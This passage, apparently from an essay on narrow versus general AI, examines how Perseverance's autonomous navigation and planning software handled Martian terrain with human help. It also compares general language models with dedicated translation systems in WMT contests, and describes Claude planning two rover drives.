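His other assumption, that people would have to write the encyclopedia, turned out to be wrong. Networks can extract much of its content from ordinary text. He was right that no list could contain every fact about the number of chairs in a room, but a network can often answer a new question without storing such a list. Weaver was therefore closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed. The surrounding words often settle the meaning of "pen" if the system has already learned from billions of other words what pens and boxes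 are like.

A dedicated engine may learn only what affects its translations. Training on pairs of English and French sentences rewards it for distinguishing a playpen from a writing pen, but not for learning how much a playpen costs or whether it is safe to leave a child in one, unless those facts affect the French. An engine trained only to translate into Finnish would gain less from working out what "it" refers to than one trained to translate into French. This fits Drexler's view that a translation system can know a great deal and still only translate, but it also suggests that the task influences what the system learns.

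The most cautious conclusion is that the tenant's engine has learned enough about leases, kitchens and football to choose the right words most of the time. A translation system built on a general language model is different, because most of its knowledge, including its knowledge of playpens, came from learning to predict all kinds of text before anyone trained it to translate. Its developers may still restrict it to translation.

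## Does coping with an unpredictable planet require general intelligence?

Perseverance's record suggests that a rover can cope with an unpredictable planet without general intelligence. By October 2026 it had driven more than 45 kilometres on Mars, and AutoNav, which can only drive, had chosen most of the route. The rover's designers could not list everything it might meet, and nobody was near enough to pull it out if it sank into sand. Translation engines don't face these difficulties, because the text doesn't change while they work and a user who gets a bad translation can try again. How much the rover's record proves about narrow AI depends on how much people on Earth contributed.

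### Why the rover drives itself

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. If a driver on Earth saw a rock in the rover's path and told it to stop, the command would arrive about 25 minutes after the rover sent the picture. By then, a rover moving at Perseverance's top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second would have travelled about 63 metres.

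The rover also has few chances to communicate. Orbiting spacecraft relay its data to Earth, and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) usually send it at most one plan per *sol*, or Martian day. In *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* (2026), JPL roboticist Vandi Verma compared the rover's situation to being alone in a desert with "one phone call a day" to ask where you are.

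Engineers can plan a short drive by hand from pictures taken at the last stop. Farther away, rocks hide the ground behind them and the pictures show too little detail. Perseverance's predecessor, Curiosity, could find its own way over such ground, but only slowly, because it had to stop and process new pictures before each short step. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) gives its average speed as about 103 metres an hour when it only followed a route, and 11.3 when it also tracked its true position and avoided hazards.

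Curiosity's software also treated the rover as a disk wide enough to cover it whichever way it faced. This kept the calculations simple but ruled out many gaps the real rover could have driven through. Some possible landing sites for Perseverance had areas where rocks covered up to 15% of the ground. In terrain like that, Curiosity's method had almost no chance of finding a 100-metre path.

### One drive, a metre at a time

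Before a drive, JPL's *rover planners*, the engineers who drive the rover, study the latest pictures and choose waypoints for it to pass through. (In December 2025 a general model chose them for two drives.) The planners can also mark keep-out zones that the rover must not enter and keep-in zones that it must not leave. AutoNav then has to find a safe way from one waypoint to the next.

The software starts with two pictures from cameras mounted side by side. A nearby rock shifts more between the pictures than a distant one, so the size of the shift gives the distance. From thousands of these distances, the software builds an elevation map, a grid of ground heights around the rover. It looks as far as 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

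The software also has to work out how far the rover has moved, because wheels can turn without getting anywhere. *Visual odometry* does this by finding features such as pebbles in one pair of pictures, finding them again in the next pair, and calculating what movement would explain the change. Suppose a rock is 5 metres ahead. The wheels turn far enough to travel 1 metre, but the rock is now 4.4 metres away. The rover has moved only 0.6 metres, so its slip is 40%:

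slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels turned)

AutoNav then compares possible paths. In the default settings before landing, it considered 1,694 in each cycle, according to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020). It ranks the paths by an estimate of how good each one is, then checks them for safety in that order until one passes. The safety check takes a lot of computing, so a good ranking saves time. The paper proposed using machine learning to improve the ranking, while still using the safety check to determine which paths the rover could take.

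The check finds the highest and lowest points in the patch of ground where each wheel might end up. From these it calculates the worst possible tilt, the worst strain on the suspension and the smallest gap between the rover's belly and the ground. In a simplified example, two wheels are 2.4 metres apart, and the ground could be 0 to 5 centimetres high under the left wheel and 20 to 30 centimetres high under the right. The largest possible height difference is 30 centimetres, which is a tilt of about 7 degrees.

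On a slippery slope the rover may drift, so the software enlarges the patches. If the larger patch on the right included a 75-centimetre ledge, the worst case would rise to about 18 degrees. With a limit of 16 degrees, AutoNav would reject the path, even if the wheel would probably miss the ledge.

The rover drives about a metre along the path that passes, and the cycle starts again. Unlike Curiosity, Perseverance does most of this work while its wheels are turning. It therefore plans each step using a map whose newest pictures were taken two steps earlier, and must allow for errors in predicting where it will be. McHenry and colleagues estimated that it would drive less than half as fast without this overlap.

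If AutoNav finds no safe path, the drive ends and the planners decide what to do. Other checks stop the rover if its tilt, slip or motor current passes a limit. The engineers call all these interruptions faults, but many are routine. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) reports that an autonomous drive normally ends with a fault because the rover has run out of time. Most failures to find a path are also acceptable, since the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about.

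AutoNav can do all this without identifying anything. The elevation map records only heights, so a boulder and a crashed spacecraft of the same shape would look the same on it. The variety of Martian terrain is therefore less of a problem than it seems, because AutoNav uses the same calculation for every new arrangement of rocks.

### How much of the driving is autonomous?

Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025, "over 90%" of it autonomously. The rover chose its own path for a smaller share of the distance, according to the figures for each driving mode, though most people would take "over 90%" to be that share.

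| What the rover does | Share of distance, September 2024 | Share of distance, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps the terrain and steers around hazards | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Maps the terrain and stops at hazards | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Maps the terrain but follows the path from Earth regardless | 15.3% | 23.4%, including driving without a map |
| Follows the path from Earth without a map | 9.2% | Included above |

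Verma and colleagues count the first three rows as autonomous driving, which came to 91% in September 2024. In the third row, the rover makes a terrain map but doesn't use it to steer. It was free to steer around obstacles for only about 75% of the distance. Some of the same engineers used more careful wording in an earlier paper, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), where they wrote that AutoNav had been used "to evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres.

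By December 2025 Perseverance had driven almost 32 kilometres while free to choose its path. The previous record for distance that a rover had evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, set over 14 years by Opportunity, which landed in 2004. Perseverance also averages about 93 metres an hour when avoiding hazards, slightly faster than when it follows a fixed path, so using AutoNav no longer slows a rover down. In 2023 it crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in about a third of the time that earlier NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023).

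On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one sol, a record for any planet, and was free to steer itself for 403 of them. The team helped with this too, by having the rover start as soon as its motors were warm and by using the slope of the ground to work out how late it could drive before the Sun shone into its cameras. Glare still limits the rover, which has to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading towards the Sun.

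NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. The rover's total reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October, its 2,006th sol, passing Opportunity's 45.16, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Perseverance covered that distance in five and a half years, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity.

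### Planning the day and choosing rocks

Besides driving, a rover has to take pictures, use its instruments, warm its motors before they move, and sleep to recharge, because simply being awake drains the battery. For more than two years after landing, people fixed the time of each activity in advance. They could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time. When an activity finished early, the rover often stayed awake with nothing to do.

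Since 5 October 2023, a program called the On Board Planner has set the rover's schedule. People still choose the activities and the conditions for each one. The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or finishes earlier or later than expected, or when a timer runs out. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the planner does this between 5 and 55 times a sol, and about 16 times on average.

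The planner shares a processor with about a fiftieth of the computing power of a modern phone, so its designers kept it simple. It adds activities to the schedule one at a time and never moves one it has already placed. Suppose it schedules a weather measurement for eleven o'clock, although any time before two would do. If the next activity is a photograph that needs the light at eleven, and the rover can't do both at once, the planner leaves out the photograph. A program that could *backtrack* would move the measurement. Without backtracking, the planner usually finishes within 30 seconds, but people sometimes have to pay attention to the order in which it considers the activities.

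The best available measure of the planner's benefit comes from optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy left over. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, found that 96% of them succeeded over more than 300 sols, adding about 7.7% to the activities that people had definitely scheduled. He called the analysis informal, and it doesn't compare the planner with the old method on similar sols. He thought the planner helped more by saving energy, so that the rover needed fewer sols just to recharge, but he gave no figure for this. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, wrote that idle time had fallen "significantly".

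The engineers could not test every sol the planner might face, because a cold morning or a slow drive changes everything scheduled after it, and each change can lead to others. Reich and Chien write, "Unbounded problem space must be discretized into finite number of tests." The team tested each ability separately, such as heating a motor or recovering from a failed activity, and then tried the planner on plans from about 500 sols of real operations. By September 2025 the planner had run the rover for 656 sols, and no fault had forced the team to return to the old method.

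Another program, AEGIS, chooses rocks to study. The rover may stop in a new place with hours of daylight left, before scientists on Earth have seen any pictures of it. AEGIS looks for the outlines of rocks in a picture and measures each rock's size, shape, brightness and distance. It discards any that the rover can't safely observe, then ranks the rest by a profile scientists have set. Finally, it points SuperCam, an instrument that can fire a laser at a rock to find out what it is made of.

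JPL reports that AEGIS had selected 293 targets for Perseverance by 11 May 2026. The best evidence of its accuracy comes from Curiosity, which has used AEGIS since 2016. In the first year, over 93% of the targets AEGIS chose were the kind scientists wanted, compared with about 24% expected from pointing the instrument blindly.

One rock that AEGIS chose for Perseverance provided the first evidence at the landing site of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system. The program had only matched the rock to a profile. Scientists had decided which visible properties to look for, and they interpreted the measurements. AEGIS also chooses only where to point an instrument, and people still decide where to drill.

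### Ground with nothing to track

A 75-metre stretch of smooth, uniform ground stopped two of Perseverance's drives in late November 2024, as the rover climbed towards Lookout Hill on the rim of Jezero Crater. Visual odometry often failed there because the pictures, though clear, contained almost no features that the software could find again in the next pair.

Maimone and colleagues give the overall success rate of visual odometry as 99.83%. They also report that this stretch caused 34 failures, or 42% of all those up to December 2025. These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much worse the software did there:

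34 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 81 failures in the whole mission

81 ÷ 0.0017 ≈ 48,000 updates in the whole mission

If the updates were evenly spaced over 42.3 kilometres, there was one about every 0.9 metres, which fits the rover's usual steps of about a metre. The smooth stretch would then have had about 85 updates, and the software would have failed on 34 of them, or 40%. Everywhere else, it failed about 47 times in 48,000 updates, or once in 1,000. It was therefore about 400 times as likely to fail on the smooth stretch.

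A success rate of 99.83% is excellent, but it comes mostly from ground with plenty of pebbles, so it would be a poor guide to how the rover would manage on a plain as smooth as this one. The failures are a clear case of brittleness, the sharp loss of competence that Lenat and Feigenbaum described in expert systems.

However, the rover was in no immediate danger, because its software stops it when visual odometry fails repeatedly. Without visual odometry, the rover can't easily distinguish moving forward from digging itself into sand. Stopping was the right response, but repeating the same drive with the same settings would probably have led to another stop.

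The planners got the rover across by thinking about what the check was for. According to its mechanical specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels through 20 metres without moving forward, so it needed to confirm its progress only once every 20 metres, not every metre. The ground had also been firm, so the wheels were unlikely to sink. For the drive on 3 December, the planners turned off the usual protection and wrote commands that required one successful update every 20 metres. Failures continued for the first 26 metres, but visual odometry worked normally again once the rover reached ground with more features.

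AutoNav could not have produced this solution, which required knowing why the check existed, finding a fact about the wheels in an engineering document, and judging that the ground was firm enough to justify the risk.

### Ground that gives way

A few weeks earlier, the team had expected an easy climb up Summerland Trail, which rose at 15 to 20 degrees and looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the soil was much looser than it looked, and the wheels slipped so badly that many drives ended early, even after the team raised the slip limits.

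The planners noticed rocks showing through the soil on the northern side of the hill and guessed that the ground there would be less slippery. To reach it, they drove the rover across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once. The climb took just over three weeks. At another site, Midtoya, the slip exceeded 94%, so a metre of wheel movement took the rover less than 6 centimetres. The scientists had wanted to study bedrock there, but they gave up and went elsewhere.

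Spirit, Opportunity's twin, was less lucky. In spring 2009 its wheels broke through a thin crust and sank into the loose sand underneath. One of its six wheels had stopped working three years earlier. Engineers at JPL filled a test bed with similar soil and spent months trying to find a way out with a test rover, but Spirit never got free. NASA gave up trying to move it in January 2010 and lost contact two months later.

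Cameras can measure the shape of a crust but can't show whether it will hold a rover's weight. Perseverance has much better software than Spirit had, but its elevation map would still look the same for thin crust and solid ground of the same shape. Visual odometry would detect slip only after the wheels had started to lose their grip. This usually leaves enough time to stop and back out, but it may not always.

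The Ingenuity helicopter travelled to Mars with Perseverance and made 72 flights, though NASA had planned up to five test flights. It had a problem much like the one on Lookout Hill. It estimated its movement by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera, and by January 2024 it was flying over sand ripples with very little for the camera to track. After one flight ended in an emergency landing, engineers ordered a short hop to find out where the helicopter was. On the way down, it probably lost track of its sideways movement. It hit the slope of a ripple, and its rotor blades broke.

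Perseverance and Ingenuity had trouble for almost the same reason. A rover can stop and wait for instructions from engineers on Earth, but a helicopter in the air has to land, and it must track its own motion to land safely.

### Who worked out what was wrong

In all these cases, the software at most detected a symptom, such as slipping wheels or pictures it couldn't match. People identified the cause and devised a remedy where there was one.

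The same was true when AutoNav stopped being useful for two months in spring 2024. The rover had reached steeper and rockier ground, where AutoNav kept failing to find paths that passed its safety checks. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav had a tilt limit of 16 degrees, which engineers had based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. The limit had rarely mattered on the crater floor. The planners guided Perseverance through the difficult area by hand, while a new group looked for ways to make AutoNav less cautious.

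Engineers used simulations to check that the rover could safely handle slopes steeper than its 16-degree limit, then raised the limit and changed other settings and parts of the software. That autumn Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes steeper than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation. Its wheels and cameras had not changed, so the old limit was the engineers' choice and had been stricter than the rover needed.

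Other problems were harder to diagnose. In 2023 two steering motors stalled on successive sols, although the rocks beside the wheels looked small. After talking to the scientists, the engineers concluded that most of each rock's bulk was held firmly underground. They changed how they drove in that area so that the rover would turn on the spot less often.

The engineers also found a fault in a computer chip from tiny inconsistencies. They were preparing software to let the rover find its position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. When they ran it several times with identical data, the results differed, though by less than a millimetre. A memory test then revealed at least 46 faulty bits, which could change from 1 to 0 within seconds. The team wrote software to avoid the faulty parts of the memory and had the rover compare the results of at least two runs before accepting a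 position. The positioning software first worked in full on 2 February 2026, when the rover's first attempt failed but the next two agreed.

These examples come largely from engineers' accounts of their difficulties, so they exaggerate how much people had to do. Engineers don't write case studies about the rocks that AutoNav drove around without trouble, and there must have been thousands of those. But when a problem was new to the designers as well as to the rover, people consistently had to solve it in these examples.

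François Chollet distinguishes a system's adaptability from its developers' foresight. When AutoNav finds a way through an unfamiliar group of boulders, the arrangement is new, but its designers had prepared it for that kind of problem. When pebbles disappeared from the pictures, the problem was new to the software, and people had to adapt. They often turned their solution into a new setting or program afterwards. On Summerland Trail, for example, they first used tables of expected slip that allowed AutoNav to keep driving with slip above 50%. The software could then handle more of the planet's conditions, but only after people had understood the problem.

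### A few measurements and a way to stop

Perseverance's designers dealt with an open world by reducing it to a few measurements. AutoNav works mainly with heights, tilt, clearance and slip, while the On Board Planner works with time, energy and temperature. If a measurement leaves its acceptable range, the rover stops or abandons the activity, and people handle anything the measurements don't cover.

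The elevation map is rather like one of the micro-worlds that Dreyfus criticised, since it omits almost everything about Mars except its shape. But Perseverance doesn't test his argument against micro-worlds, because nobody expects AutoNav's map to develop into an understanding of Mars. The rover makes a new map every metre and uses it only to decide where to put its wheels.

METEO, the weather translator, divided the work in a similar way by passing unfamiliar sentences to human translators. The skin-disease program that diagnosed a car with measles had no such safeguard. A narrow system is much safer if it can detect that it is outside its operating conditions, even if it cannot determine what to do next.

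This method works only if the danger affects something the system measures, early enough for it to stop. Small, sharp rocks punctured Curiosity's wheels early in its mission. The rover's AutoNav did not avoid these rocks, according to JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*. Its designers had built it to detect obstacles that could block or tip the rover, and these rocks did neither. Every measurement the software made stayed in range while the damage grew, so nothing triggered a stop. People found the holes by looking at pictures of the wheels.

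AutoNav therefore coped with an unpredictable planet without general intelligence, but the mission relied on people who had it. The rover's success is good evidence that a narrow system can handle many variations on a familiar kind of problem. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could manage alone on Mars for five years. It also doesn't prove that only people could handle new kinds of problems, since JPL designed these programs to leave those to the team.

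### Human drivers also call for help

One reply is that people also work within limits. Someone driving in thick fog relies on a few cues, such as the white line at the edge of the road, and stops when they disappear. A driver whose car is stuck in mud calls a tow truck. We wouldn't conclude that either driver lacks general intelligence. Rover planners with years of experience misjudged Summerland Trail from its appearance, much as a driver might misjudge a muddy field.

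Knowing when to ask for help is useful for any agent, and Morris and colleagues include it among the abilities a general system should have, so stopping to ask is not in itself a sign of narrowness. But the rover does this in a much simpler way than a person does. It stops when a number passes a limit that someone else chose, whereas a person may stop because something seems odd, without having decided beforehand what would count as odd.

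People also have more options after they stop. A driver stuck in mud can push floor mats under the wheels, walk to a farm to borrow a tractor, or decide that the trip isn't worth the trouble. AutoNav can only try another path, and if none is safe, it has no other options. It could not have decided to leave Midtoya, because that meant weighing the scientific value of the bedrock against the time needed to reach it. Drexler's distinction between knowledge and task applies here too. A more detailed map of Midtoya might have helped AutoNav drive there, but not decide whether to go.

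However, the JPL team's success does not show that any human driver would have done better than AutoNav. The team could spend days or weeks on these problems, with a full-scale test rover, engineering records and geologists to consult. At its largest, the robotic operations team had 60 engineers. A single astronaut at the wheel might have recognised the smooth ground on Lookout Hill at once, but would probably not have known that the rover could free itself after 20 metres of spinning its wheels.

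That expertise is expensive and can be hard to keep. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team in late 2024 and 2025. Because of budget cuts, the project replaced only 40% of them.

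## What happens when general models do the specialists' work

General language models now translate better than most older engines built only for translation, and developers have turned some of these models into new specialist translation systems. In December 2025, a general model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, but it did part of the human planners' work, and the rover's AutoNav system continued to do the driving.

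### How WMT compares translations

The best evidence on translation comes from the main contest at the WMT conference. The organisers collect new texts each year so that the test material is unlikely to be in the systems' training data. The 2025 texts included opinion articles from that February, conversations on the social network Mastodon, transcripts of YouTube videos and a story by an amateur writer. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers chose texts originally written in the source language because translated source text can distort the results.

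For most language pairs, professional annotators mark each error in a translation as minor or major and give the passage a score from 0 to 100. Small differences between the average scores may be due to chance, so the organisers group the systems into *clusters*. Suppose three systems average 84, 83 and 76. If the first two do not differ significantly in a statistical test but both score significantly higher than the third, they share the top cluster and both count as winners.

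Such a tie may only mean that the scoring was too coarse to separate the systems. In one comparison in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), scores from WMT's annotation put seven of eight systems in a single cluster, while a more detailed method divided the same eight into seven clusters.

### General models take the lead

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, won nine of the 11 language pairs in 2024, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). Human translations were in the top cluster for seven of the 11.

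The 2025 contest was larger and harder. The organisers evaluated 60 systems, 36 of which participants had entered. The other 24 were language models and popular online services, whose translations the organisers collected themselves. For news, speech and social media, they used a program to predict which texts would be difficult and kept the hardest. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top cluster in only six of 15 pairs.

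That does not mean Gemini translates better than the best human translators, because the human versions came from particular translators and others might have scored higher. The organisers also chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, so the contest provides little evidence about translating leases or drug labels.

Konstantin Dranch, one of the organisers, reported in his slides, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025), that large language models beat the dedicated neural engines, including Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, in every task. But most of the participants' own entries were also based on language models, usually fine-tuned for translation. The engines that lost were therefore of an older design, and their defeat doesn't show that specialising is a mistake.

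Automatic scores would have produced a different winner. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair except one, but people rated it considerably lower than the leading systems. In 2024, an entry from the translation company Unbabel had also led the automatic ranking but not the human one.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which gives the contest organisers' automatic scores, warns that these may favour systems that re-rank their own output. Such a system might write 20 translations of a passage, score them all with a program similar to the one the contest uses, and submit the highest scorer. That is sometimes the best translation, but sometimes it only has features that the program overrates.

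Researchers ran six *test suites*, sets of examples designed to expose particular kinds of error, and found that even the strongest systems of 2025 had trouble with non-standard writing, complex sentences and specialist terms. In some languages, the systems also chose the wrong grammatical gender. Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Fiction was the easiest, but the organisers had not selected it for difficulty, as they had with the speech.

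### The 2026 results

In 2026 the contest began to test more than plain translation. WMT's plans included instructions to use a formal or informal tone, follow a glossary, keep a file's format or reproduce expressive spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu". These instructions probably suited general models, which developers train to follow many kinds of instruction. The organisers also planned to have people judge every system except the obviously bad ones, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones.

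Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the human scores for 44 systems in 16 language pairs. Human translators working from scratch came first. The six strongest automatic systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and four entries called TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. On the same passages, these six scored within about 3 points of each other on the 100-point scale.

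The ranking below first place depends on how the scores are averaged. Human *post-editors*, who correct a machine's draft, came eighth when every passage counted equally but second when every document counted equally. Only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations, so the result doesn't show that people would also have won in Kazakh or Thai.

At least four of the six strongest systems were general models or made from them. Gemini and GPT-5.5 are general models, and Lumen is a smaller one that its developers trained further for translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes how UvA-MT prompts language models to produce a translation and then improve it, and has other models vote between pairs of candidates.

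Text that accompanied a video or screenshot was harder to translate than text alone. Annotators compared those translations with the original video or picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on them, against 88.6 on the other documents.

Kanojia and colleagues also entered their own system, which allows a closer comparison between large general models and smaller translation models. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and a program chose one version of each, mainly by its automatic score. People rated the chosen translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini within about 2 points of the six leaders, but rated those by the five smaller models, most of them built for translation, 14 to 17 points below all six. The leaders scored about as well on the documents assigned to the smaller models as on the rest, so those documents were no harder.

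The automatic scores were misleading for two of the dedicated models. Google's TranslateGemma scored higher on average than both large general models, and Tencent's HY-MT1.5 scored only slightly lower than them. People gave the chosen TranslateGemma translations an average of 54.1 and the HY-MT1.5 ones 52.8, compared with 80.9 for Gemini's and 79.0 for GPT-5.5's. Both dedicated models used their own fixed request format instead of the organisers' prompt, so they may have lost some points by missing instructions rather than by translating badly.

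Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one that ranked translations humans wrote from scratch about 13th on average, although people ranked them first, and put post-edited translations near the top. Its developers suggested that it might favor translations that stay close to the original's structure, or might have been rewarding polish.

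### Specialists made from general models

Lumen is the best evidence for specialising, because people judged its translations. Alibaba built it from Qwen3-14B, a general model with 14 billion weights. Lumen scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the passages where Kanojia and colleagues' program had chosen a large model's translation, and about 2 points lower where the program had chosen a smaller model's.

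In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained the general model on more text in the contest's languages and subjects, then fine-tuned it on translations and instructions. Next, the model wrote eight translations of each text, and a larger model scored them. The researchers paired the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, and trained the model to make the better translation in each pair more likely.

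Lumen still followed instructions less well than its developers wanted, so they used a general model with 32 billion weights as a teacher. Lumen wrote a translation, the teacher calculated its own probability for each possible next word, and training moved Lumen's probabilities towards the teacher's. General models therefore provided Lumen's starting point, its scores and the target for its final training.

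Cohere, a Canadian AI company, provides a more direct comparison because it built a translation model on the same foundation as its general model, Command A+. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the translation model scored 83.6 on the WMT26 texts and the general model 76.5, with a language model as judge. On the same texts, DeepL's newest system scored 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. On a test of specialist terms, Cohere's translation model scored 89.7 and its general model 68.7.

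The advantage almost disappears on an older set of texts with a different automatic score, where the general model was slightly ahead, by 81.0 to 80.6. Cohere had also used the first scoring method to select training examples, which may have taught the translation model to do well under that kind of scoring. The paper discloses that its lead author helps to organise the WMT contest.

Tencent released its latest translation models, Hy-MT3, in November 2026. The largest has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each piece of text. The table gives some results from *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) on WMT26 texts. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem in writing before it translated.

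| System | Type | Tencent's score | Score from a different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | General | 92.57 | 83.46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoning | General | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | General | 89.19 | 81.27 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Translation | 85.63 | 81.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | General | 83.68 | 79.18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoning | General, 3 billion active weights | 76.32 | 74.79 |
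| Microsoft Translator | Translation | 66.53 | 66.96 |

Tencent's score averages the ratings of two language models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also came first, and it may have favoured its own translations. But it is probably a strong translator, because the other judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked it just behind Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. GPT-OSS-120B also put Hy-MT3 less than a point behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so whether Hy-MT3 has nearly caught up with the best general models depends on the judge. There is also reason for caution because people rated two earlier Tencent systems, Shy-hunyuan-MT and HY-MT1.5, well below their automatic scores.

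Hy-MT3 much more clearly beats a general model of its own size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also uses about 3 billion weights at a time, and it scored at least 6 points lower with both judges, even with reasoning. Goldfeder and colleagues predicted this result for a specialist with comparable resources. The best general models are ahead partly because they have far more resources. Their developers can justify those resources because the same model does many other jobs.

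A larger model seems to help most when a translation depends on specialist knowledge. On a Chinese–English test of such texts, with neither model using reasoning, Hy-MT3 scored 88.93 and the much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.30. Tencent's researchers thought the larger model had more room to store facts about the world.

But Hy-MT3 did very well at translating video games, where the program must use the game's own terms and leave its formatting codes intact. It used the wrong term in 0.08% of samples, compared with 0.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and human judges rated it slightly higher overall. The team behind the game *Honor of Kings* supplied training data and helped design the evaluation, so Hy-MT3 was tested on the kind of work it had been trained to do.

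Tencent hasn't said whether it made Hy-MT3 by fine-tuning a general model, so Hy-MT3's results can't show how much of a specialist model's performance comes from general training. Lumen and Cohere's model both began as general models, which their developers then specialised. This is almost the reverse of the old hope of building general AI by combining narrow systems.

### Claude plans two drives

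Rover planners normally set Perseverance's waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart, but Claude chose them for drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. JPL led the demonstration and worked with Anthropic, and both have described it.

According to Anthropic, the engineers first gave Claude background information from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. JPL reports that Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, wrote the commands in the rover's command language, and criticised and revised its work.

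Before sending the plan to Mars, the engineers ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure its software could carry them out safely. They also made a few small changes. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the planners divided that part of the route more finely.

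Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. AutoNav still did the driving. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the alternative paths the rover's software compared as it drove.

This is a good example of a general model taking on a new job without being redesigned. The engineers gave Claude information and instructions, and neither account mentions any special training for the task. The job also involved interpreting a landscape, which AutoNav can't do. But people chose the job, prepared the background material and checked the result.

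The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the distance Perseverance had travelled by then. Neither account compares Claude's route with a human-planned one over the same ground, so it isn't clear whether Claude planned better or worse than the team would have. The drives went smoothly, so they did not show whether Claude could have worked out how to cross the featureless ground on Lookout Hill or what was making the steering motors stall.

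Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes. If they are right, that could matter a great deal to a team that has lost experienced people and can't replace them all. But the estimate was published by the company that makes Claude, and two drives are too few to test it.

### What keeps dedicated systems in use

The general models' advantage in quality is often too small to decide which system people should use. Anyone who needs the best translation of a difficult text has good reason to choose a leading general model. A shop with millions of product descriptions may be better off with a system that scores a few points lower if it is much cheaper to run.

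*Hy-MT3* estimates the amount of computation roughly as

2 × active weights × tokens written

where *tokens* are words or parts of words. Suppose a translation is 150 tokens long. A dedicated model with 3 billion active weights needs about 0.9 trillion calculations to write it. A general model with 30 billion active weights needs 9 trillion. If the general model first writes 1,350 tokens of reasoning, it needs 90 trillion, a hundred times as many as the dedicated model.

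The reasoning also makes the user wait. Kocmi and colleagues considered the delay and the cost too great for large-scale use, so they trained Cohere's translation model to work without reasoning. They also built an optional mode that takes extra steps, but it raised the score on the WMT26 texts by less than a point. The tenant in Lisbon might not notice a few seconds' delay when she translates a clause of her lease, but she would when using the program to talk to her landlord.

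Cost and speed matter much less for planning a rover's route. A model has only one plan a day to write, so it can run for several minutes, and its computing time is likely to be cheap compared with an engineer's time. But AutoNav makes decisions while the rover is driving, so it can't wait for an answer from a model on Earth.

The rover could not run such a model itself with its present main computer, which has 256 megabytes of working memory. The smallest version of Hy-MT3 has 1.8 billion weights. Even if each weight took up only four bits, the weights alone would need

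1.8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 0.9 billion bytes

or about 900 megabytes. That is over three times as much memory as the rover has, and AutoNav also needs room for its maps.

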